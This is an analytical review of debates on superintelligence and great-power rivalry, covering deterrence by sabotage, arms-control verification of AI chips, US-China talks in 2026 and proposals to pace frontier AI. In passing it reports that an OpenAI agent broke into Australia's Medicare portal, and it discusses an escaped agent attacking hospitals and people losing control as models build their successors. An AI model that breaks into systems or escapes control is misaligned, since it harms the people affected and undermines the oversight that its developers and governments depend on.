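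In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to do what its rival forbids without crossing a red line, and the rival must be able to explain that line and monitor it. The rival must also have the means and the will to respond. The response must harm the state more than the forbidden act would benefit it, and the state's leaders must care about that harm. Abecassis thinks the red line is the weakest part of MAIM.

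One problem is that the line comes late. A company could use the same AI system to write ordinary software one week and to do AI research the next. Another problem is that a company could hand its research over to AI a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in coding agents' work for AI engineers. Training a model to program better also tends to make it better at AI research, whether or not its developer wants that, and the model may improve further after training as people learn to use it.

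Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Talks between governments could make the threshold clearer over time.

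The example supports ambiguity about the size of an offence more than ambiguity about whether it has happened. A blackout is obvious to everyone, but a recursion might look from outside like a month of heavy use at a data centre.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that MAIM depends on states being able to observe one another's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. In 2026 OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know far less than the company. A delay of that length would be tolerable if a recursion lasted a year, but if it lasted two months, states would have almost no time left to check the evidence, consult ministers and act.

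Software progress makes detection harder. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, which would be much easier to hide. A state seeking dominance would still want as many chips as it could get, since more chips can run more AI researchers, so the largest data centres would remain the best places to watch. But satellite images would show the same buildings and much the same heat whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to develop a better training method. Spies would have to learn what the software was doing, and a single important idea could fit in a short document.

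Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, from which they would learn much more than from spying. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to get them by threatening to respond when the rival crosses it. The state might instead have to threaten ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and governments resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process, in which states begin with espionage and later add verification.

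### Would sabotage stop the project?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, wrote one of the first critiques of MAIM. Restating it, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could use it to block the attack, removing the threat when it was most needed.

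Abecassis expects sabotage to slow AI development without halting it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and save copies regularly. If they notice tampering after a week, they can return to the last good copy and lose about a week's work. The Stuxnet worm, often cited as a triumph of sabotage, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would encounter several types of machine run by different operators, who could switch off the power once they saw what was happening. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, which he admits are a limited sample, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly.

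Hendrycks and Khoja point to better targets. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting these targets would take time and money that a company could otherwise spend on getting ahead. Cutting the chip supply would be the most damaging over time but would do little to stop a recursion already running on chips the rival owns.

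Rehman and his colleagues also object that a state would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as it would through sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose a state values success at 100 and being sabotaged at −10. If sabotage works with probability *q*, the project is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average. If the state values giving up at 0, it is better off giving up only when *q* is above 100/110, or about 91%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the loss from sabotage, and how it changes if a state that gives up expects to lose 20 because its rival may get ahead anyway.

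| Loss from sabotage | Chance of sabotage needed if holding back costs nothing | Chance needed if holding back costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91% | No chance is high enough |
| 50 | 67% | 80% |
| 100 | 50% | 60% |

To raise the loss from 10 to 100, the saboteur would have to threaten much more than the AI project. Abecassis similarly argues that MAIM begins as deterrence by denial but would probably have to become deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate, because the prize is so large. The last column also shows that even the certainty of sabotage will not deter a state that expects to lose more by holding back.

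*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) calculates how much a country must stand to lose from racing before it prefers to pause, with separate calculations for the leader and the country behind it. Under MAIM, the same threat may therefore deter one country but not the other.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a project. The threat makes a rival spend money on protection and steers it away from the most dangerous methods, especially recursion. If the rival carries on, it reveals its intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think sabotage would slow AI rather than stop it permanently, and they count this in its favour because mutual sabotage would slow down two countries that a race would otherwise speed up. This delay is the best argument for a limited version of MAIM, but its value depends on what people do with the extra time, and two governments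 busy sabotaging each other may not use it to negotiate.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state that can sabotage a rival may still be afraid to do so. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear retaliation, and the United States might then dismiss their threats as a bluff. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, though they think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

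In an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. For MAIM to restrain the United States, China would also have to act on that belief, and the United States would have to give way. If each of these two further steps also had a 70% chance, given the step before it, the chance of all three would be about one third.

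Hendrycks and Khoja say intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects or prepare cyberattacks against them, since that is their job. They expect opinion to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, much as it changed after the invention of nuclear weapons. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each description could be accurate from a different government's point of view, which would make the threat believable but also make retaliation more likely.

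Whether states will ever have good reason to make the threat depends largely on how quickly a lead grows. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney argued that a gap of a few months matters much more during a recursion. If an AI system's research output doubles once a year, a rival three months behind has about 84% of the leader's output. If it doubles every month, the same rival has only an eighth. Mazarr doubts that progress will be so sudden. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would offer a chance of complete dominance.

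Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in MAIM's terms yet, according to Mazarr's 2026 essay. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest. This counts against the claim that MAIM is already the default. The two countries may well be spying on each other's laboratories, but a state is deterred only if it knows about the threat and changes its plans in response.

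### Staying vulnerable or becoming harder to hurt

The practical dispute is about how well countries should protect their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain visible and vulnerable, because a secret, heavily defended race would cause panic. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost all hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

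Critics at RAND propose nearly the opposite. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but would watch them closely. Each would also keep up in AI and make its data centres and society better able to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience, and want to leave later leaders as many options as possible. Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher course, without endorsing it, in which the United States would protect and conceal its AI projects and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. That would preserve the chance of an American victory, which the United States would have to give up under MAIM.

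Rehman and his colleagues warn that constant readiness to attack could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from superintelligence, not from MAIM. They are right that two frightened states would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks even without a doctrine of sabotage. But such a doctrine gives them another reason to break into each other's networks in peacetime. A state that discovers the intruders may not know whether they came to watch a training run or to switch off the electricity before a war.

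A threat also needs to come with a promise of restraint, because China has little reason to stop a project if it expects the United States to finish its own and use it against China. Hendrycks and Khoja say states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that this overlooks ways of building trust. They ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

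Patell and Guest accept that this would be difficult. A president who breaks a public promise risks embarrassment, but that matters little compared with world domination. Money spent today as a sign of good faith may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Even if other governments believe the current president, they may not trust the next one, or may expect power to change the people who hold it. Stronger measures would make it harder to trample other countries' sovereignty. For instance, developers could write respect for that sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, or build hardware that prevents an AI system from acquiring certain abilities. Some of the most effective measures depend on technology that does not exist.

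Preventing an attack may not require complete trust, because a rival will be unsure about other things too. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80% chance that it would then use it against China. The chance of all three is about 34%. If Chinese leaders would attack only when that chance was above 30%, lowering the last figure to 60% would reduce it to about 25% and prevent an attack, though nobody knows what the actual threshold is.

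MAIM would work as intended only if superintelligence developed fast enough to frighten other states but slowly enough for them to notice and respond. Their sabotage would have to do lasting damage without starting a larger war, and a state that held back would need some confidence that its rivals were doing the same. These conditions conflict, because the rapid breakthrough that would best justify sabotage is also the one spies are most likely to miss.

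Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, so that a state could act before anyone was close to superintelligence. Chip production and large data centres are far easier to see than a change in what software is doing. But such a line would also delay useful AI and apply to many projects that threaten nobody. Sabotage would also be much harder to pass off as self-defence if the target were a half-built chip factory.

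## Could rival states agree on limits and check that they are kept?

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though it hoped to revive them later. It still obstructed international inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that had already stopped. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved that it had disarmed and the United States had left it alone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that they never struck that bargain because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use whatever the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. An agreement to limit AGI would run into the same problem, because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal information that a rival could use in a war.

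### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom limit their weapons because the inspections needed to verify a deal can reveal too much. Distrust alone can't explain it, since trust would hardly matter if each state could see what the other was building. Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but if they learn too much, their own government may gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal. When deterring cheating requires more access than a state can safely grant, no agreement is possible.

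Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose that a secret weapons programme succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and that monitors detect an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Success is worth *G* to the cheat, and the programme costs *k*. A cheat that is found out, either by the monitors or because its new weapon becomes known, loses the benefits of the agreement, worth *S*. Leaving aside the discount for later payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if:

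[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

With *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, the detection rate that a deal needs rises steeply with the speed and value of cheating.

| Chance that cheating succeeds in one period (λ) | Value of success (*G*) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40 | 22% |
| 20% | 40 | 63% |
| 10% | 100 | 89% |

If superintelligence were decisive and a hidden project could reach it quickly, both λ and *G* would be high, and monitors would have to catch nearly every violation. Much looser monitoring would be enough if AI improves gradually and rivals can copy it.

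The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find an acceptable deal, however great the temptation to break it. In practice, states have mostly limited weapons that they could count without entering each other's facilities. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses. The great powers still limited their largest warships, because spies could check on the shipyards.

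### The dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology.

| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: states can agree and have several ways to check | Warships and aircraft: states can agree, but restrict inspections |
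| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states can agree, with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Any difference between a military model and a civilian one lies in its code and training, so inspectors would have to examine those. A government would refuse, because the same model might both plan its air force's supply flights and be its leading company's best product.

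They raise the same objection to an "IAEA for AI", a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector who could read a frontier model's algorithms and training data might learn a good deal about everything that uses the model, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks.

States could instead limit how they use AI. A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, for example, would not require inspecting models. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the victim of a violation could respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for drones, but it would do little to reassure anyone who expects superintelligence to disarm its owner's rivals in a day.

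### A cartel to make military AI recognisable

To find a way out of the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues proposes that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and require it to explain its decisions in terms auditors can follow. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules.

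Creating such a difference by policy has some precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Each side could then tell the other's missiles from its space rockets, though neither had moved its missiles for that purpose.

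Companies would join out of self-interest. Governments could refuse to buy unmarked military systems, and firms outside the cartel would lose that market. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion might have cost them $600 million a year.

A state could cheat by leaving out the watermark. An unmarked model in a missile would be proof of a violation, but inspectors would have to get inside the missile to find it. The Pentagon and researchers linked to the Chinese army have also been adapting commercial models, which makes military AI harder to recognise. And the cartel would do little about a civilian data centre in which AI designs its successor. Vaynman and Volpe say that their scheme works only if a lead gained in secret would be short and being first would not let a state eliminate its rivals. The scheme is sensible for managing ordinary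 military AI, but it assumes that the danger advocates of AGI limits fear most will not arise.

### Which nuclear precedents carry over?

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled the world's uranium and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Of the precedents in the literature Hatz reviews, this one applies most easily to AI. If a treaty froze AI development while American companies were ahead, China would probably see it in much the same way.

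The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded under different conditions. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. According to one study in Hatz's review, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. No event has yet shown every government the same danger from AI at once, as Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons.

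The nuclear strategy of controlling a scarce ingredient applies partly to AI. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few very expensive plants. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store is harder to detect, and a thief can copy a trained model without the chips used to train it. Mauricio Baker, in a 2023 study that Hatz covers, still thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled. This would require inspectors to concentrate on hardware and governments to develop the methods before they are needed.

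### What inspectors could check

If the United States and China agreed to notify each other before training any model above a certain size, each would want to know where the other's chips were, what they were used for and whether the records were genuine. Some of the tools for checking this exist, but no government uses them to enforce an AI treaty.

| Task | What exists | What is only proposed |
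| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the chips | Makers' sales records, satellite images of large data centres | An international register of chips |
| Locate each chip | Software that times a chip's replies | Compulsory checks under a treaty |
| Account for their use | Cloud companies' billing records, tests on small models | Checks on whole frontier training runs |
| Protect the records | Chips that can vouch for the software they run | Chips that resist tampering by a hostile state |
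| Inspect the sites | Decades of nuclear and chemical inspections | Inspections of AI data centres |

Counting chips would begin at the factories, where a register could record each chip's serial number and buyer. Smuggled chips and those sold before the register began would be harder to trace. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip hasn't moved to another continent, but not that it is still in the same building. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software for this kind of check, which customers could choose to install.

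Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, while the developer kept a detailed log of the run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the log, and rerun short stretches of the training to check that the log was genuine.

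Inspectors can reduce the work by checking a random sample of chips. If a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the run needs only 1,000 chips, the same sample has a 26% chance of catching it, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Sampling would also miss any chips that the country never declared.

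The fingerprints are useful only if the chip's owner can't forge them. Some Nvidia chips contain secret keys that let them prove what software they are running. This feature is meant to protect customers' data from the company that runs the data centre. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat this kind of protection. A state would have a far larger budget and would keep the chips in its own buildings for years. Tamper-resistant hardware is therefore the least mature part of the scheme, though seals, cameras and surprise visits could make up for some of its faults.

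Human inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips, and they could learn more than whether a country was complying, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Nuclear experts have worked on a partial solution. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show inspectors only a red or green light. An AI version might be a computer, built and checked by both countries, that would rerun part of a training log inside the data centre and report only whether the run had broken the rules. It would reveal compliance and very little else, as a deal requires under Coe and Vaynman's theory. The computer would have to run software that neither country could secretly alter, and nobody has built one for a frontier data centre.

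Even perfect records of computing power might not be enough. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed those models. Negotiators could set a lower threshold, but inspectors would then have to check many more training runs, most of them harmless.

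### Signals that a country can send alone

A government can also show restraint without waiting for a treaty, through public promises or the stronger built-in limits that Patell and Guest discuss. The United States would do this out of self-interest, to make a preventive war less likely. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. The reassurance might not have to be permanent. If China expected to catch up in three years, it would need to feel safe only until then.

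Companies' behaviour may also count as a signal. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as evidence of American state power. A White House promise of restraint will therefore be less convincing if American laboratories are visibly rushing. The verification tools would be useful here too, since China would need evidence of restraint before believing the promise.

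### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND argue that at least some cooperation would help both countries avoid outcomes that neither wants. They don't expect this cooperation to happen by itself, and they want careful diplomacy to begin at once.

The overlap in rivals' interests varies widely among Mitre's five problems. It is clearest for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, since an epidemic would cross borders. Rogue AI is similar, because an agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could break into hospital computers in Shanghai, and the Chinese government would want to know within hours. The United States and China also have reason to avoid a war that starts from a misunderstanding, although each may see some advantage in keeping the other uncertain.

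Rival states have much less room to agree on limits to wonder weapons. A country that expects to get one first would have to give up that advantage, and a country that is behind would doubt that its rival had stopped. Rivals also mostly compete over shifts in economic and military power, because one country's relative gain is the other's loss.

Rival states still need to keep secrets when they have a common interest. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. The more complex the technology, the more closely the experts had to work together, and the more each side risked giving away. Rivals could exchange a list of AI accidents fairly safely, but joint work on how to control a frontier model might teach one of them how to build it.

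### Official talks in late 2026

China and the United States have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. In September they held an AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Chinese officials called it the first under the trade consultation mechanism. The Biden administration had met with China about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

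Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold another round of the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They did not agree on any binding limit. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

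An incident channel is a good first step, because a country can send a warning without opening its laboratories to inspectors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China each to be able to send one promptly after a serious incident involving its models. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments can also only report incidents they know about, so a hotline between them would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach.

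Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the White House had said both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. The two leaders have therefore not yet described the technology precisely enough for anyone to check whether limits on it are kept. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting.

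Chinese and American experts have done some of the slow groundwork for an agreement. Researchers at CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, say that earlier exchanges with American specialists produced three reports on AI terminology alone. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements found that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can sometimes help adversaries reach an agreement.

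### Proposals to pace development

The strongest recent pressure for limits has come from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* summarises a similar argument from Anthropic. As models build their successors, rare alignment flaws could compound, and the changes could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. Anthropic wants to preserve the option to slow down or temporarily pause. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would be able to verify that the others had stopped.

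Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

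Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay is a real sacrifice, but it may not change much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably because smaller-scale research continues and other companies have not stopped.

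*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to shield themselves from competitors. Audits and risk assessments do burden a small firm more than Anthropic, and companies have used talk of danger to win favours before. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would apply first to whoever had the strongest model.

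Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic's bill would have let evaluators work without a licence, required the government to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, and overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws. The bill gives critics some reason to judge the company by the legislation it drafts as well as by its essays.

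The practical objection is that American law does not bind Chinese companies. The best Chinese model is only about three months behind, so a 90-day wait could use up the American lead in public models if Chinese companies kept going. American companies would still have some lead from the stronger models they keep for themselves, but nobody outside those companies knows how much. American evaluators could enforce the wait at home without showing China anything, but China would then have no proof that American companies were waiting. The United States would also need some way to look inside Chinese data centres before it could ask Chinese companies to wait too.

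## What does AGI do to theories of international relations?

Whether a threat of sabotage, a 90-day wait or an incident hotline would work depends on how other governments respond, which theories of international relations try to explain. Scholars developed these theories by studying states that controlled their own weapons and had to coexist with other armed states. AGI could change both conditions.

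Suppose American officials learn that a Chinese company is a year away from building superintelligence. The main theories make different predictions about what happens next.

| Theory | What matters most | Likely American response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive realism | Getting more power than anyone else | Race, and do everything possible to slow China |
| Defensive realism | Having enough security | Depends on whether the system makes attack easier and looks threatening |
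| Liberal theories | Gains from trade and agreements | Bargain over access, inspection and shared benefits |
| Constructivism | What people believe about the other side | Depends on whether officials and voters see China's AI as a threat |
| Republican theory | Limits on power, at home and abroad | Seek limits that bind American companies and officials as well as China |

The last row is partly advice, since republican theorists say more about which arrangements would keep people safe than about which ones governments will choose.

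### Offensive realism

John Mearsheimer set out offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that because great powers have no authority above them, can all hurt one another, and can't be sure what the others intend, a state that wants to survive should gain as much power as it can. *The Best Defense*, a review of the book in The National Interest, calls such states maximisers, in contrast to the "satisficers" of defensive realism, which stop seeking power when they feel reasonably secure.

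Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world, because armies struggle to conquer powers across an ocean. He made one exception, for a state with such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. A superintelligence that could disarm every rival would put the state that controlled it in the same position. An offensive realist who believes such a superintelligence is possible should therefore expect governments to do almost anything to get it first.

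In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), Tinnirello applies Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. Tinnirello thinks states will very likely use AI for war, and discusses proposals such as Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. If Mearsheimer is right, a government would follow that principle until it feared that a rival was about to break it.

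A race to build AGI does not always lead to war, even between rivals that each want as much relative power as possible. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* imagines two such rivals, a Hegemon and a Challenger. If the Hegemon pulls far ahead very quickly, the Challenger is too weak to stop it. If the Challenger is about to pull ahead, the Hegemon would like to strike but faces nuclear retaliation. If both advance slowly, a small lead is hardly worth a war. The essay concludes that AGI under its owners' control would not greatly increase the chance of conflict.

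Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, objected in a comment on the essay that this control might hold only up to some level of power. He expected officials to patch problems as worrying signs appeared and accept perhaps 5% more risk to keep up with the other side. If each such step carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, ten steps would carry about a 40% chance. The essayist accepted that the line between controlled and uncontrolled AGI was less sharp than the essay had assumed. The assumption in offensive realism that AGI strains most is that states control the power they acquire. Mearsheimer's states seek power to survive, but a state that builds a system it cannot control may lose its chance of survival as it gains power.

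American policy only partly fits offensive realism. An offensive realist would have expected the chip controls of October 2022, but not the later decision to sell China better chips for a share of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing. A defender of the theory could reply that officials misjudged their interests or did not think AGI was close. The defender may be right, but if the theory can explain both withholding chips and selling them, neither policy tests it. It would be tested if leaders agreed that superintelligence was near and the leading country still gave up a large lead in return for mutual limits.

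In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2 lost every simulated nuclear crisis that had no deadline. Payne takes this as confirming Mearsheimer's prediction that rivals seeking relative gains will exploit a state that shows restraint. But the games rewarded winning territory, so they show what happens to restraint when relative gains decide the winner. They don't settle the dispute among theorists over whether real states judge success by relative gains.

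### Defensive realism

Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz agree that states must protect themselves, but think that seeking more power usually backfires because other states unite against a state that does so. How much states frighten one another then depends on their weapons. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that it matters whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. These two factors combine into four possible worlds.

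| | Attack and defence look alike | Attack and defence look different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attack is easier** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states must arm in ways that threaten others | Peaceful states can show what they are, but an aggressor has good prospects |
| **Defence is easier** | States alarm one another, but each can still make itself secure | Safest: peaceful states can arm without alarming anyone |

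In Jervis's terms, AGI is a technology whose offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart, because the same system can repair software flaws or exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whichever it is doing. It is much harder to say whether AGI favours attack or defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest that the advantage could pass from attackers to defenders as both sides spend more. Jervis's theory works best when planners can judge what a known weapon will do, and even then they have made terrible mistakes, as in 1914, when Europe's generals expected attack to succeed despite machine guns and trenches. A system that invents new weapons could shift the advantage between attack and defence before anyone had worked out which side held it.

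Defensive realists also assume that fear turns arms races into wars. Jacquelyn Schneider disputes this in *Geopolitics of AI*, a 2026 collection edited by the historian Hal Brands. She concludes from experiments and war games that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence", as quoted in Alnajar's review of the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. If this also holds for real leaders, reassuring a frightened rival would prevent fewer wars than Jervis's theory suggests, and persuading one's own leaders that they might lose would prevent more.

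Katzke and Futerman are closer to Jervis, describing the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it doubts the other will. Good information about the other side can solve a trust dilemma, but it cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma unless it also changes what the two sides stand to gain.

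A proposal for AI chips with built-in limits offers a possible way to tell whether a state wants only enough security, as defensive realists expect, or as much power as possible, as offensive realists expect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two promises that such chips might support. The first is that AI will not significantly change the balance of power among the major states. The second is narrower and allows one state to pull ahead provided that its AI does not threaten another's sovereignty, in particular by undermining that state's nuclear deterrent. A state that wants only enough security could accept the narrower promise even as its rival grew richer, but one that wants as much power as possible could not. If China and the United States ever negotiate seriously, their demands will therefore be better evidence of their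 aims than their statements about those aims.

### Liberal theories of trade and institutions

Liberal theorists think that states can often escape the worst effects of anarchy. Countries that trade have more to lose from war, and institutions help them detect cheating and make lasting promises. On this view, AGI could promote peace. Rendall and colleagues note that rapid growth might ease tensions, encourage liberalisation and remove scarcity as a reason to fight, and that AGI could help monitor arms control. Drawing on Jim Baker's chapter in the Brands volume, they add that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would weaken the commitment problem, one of the main explanations for preventive war.

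The liberal argument that trade promotes peace assumes that countries need each other. China buys advanced chips because it cannot make enough good ones, and American companies buy Chinese goods because Chinese factories make them cheaply. A country whose robots could make nearly everything at home would lose much less by breaking off trade. AGI could therefore make countries richer and less dependent on one another, whereas liberals have usually expected countries to become more dependent on one another as they grow richer. Countries can also exploit dependence, as the United States has done with its chip controls, and this gives the countries they cut off a good reason to become less dependent.

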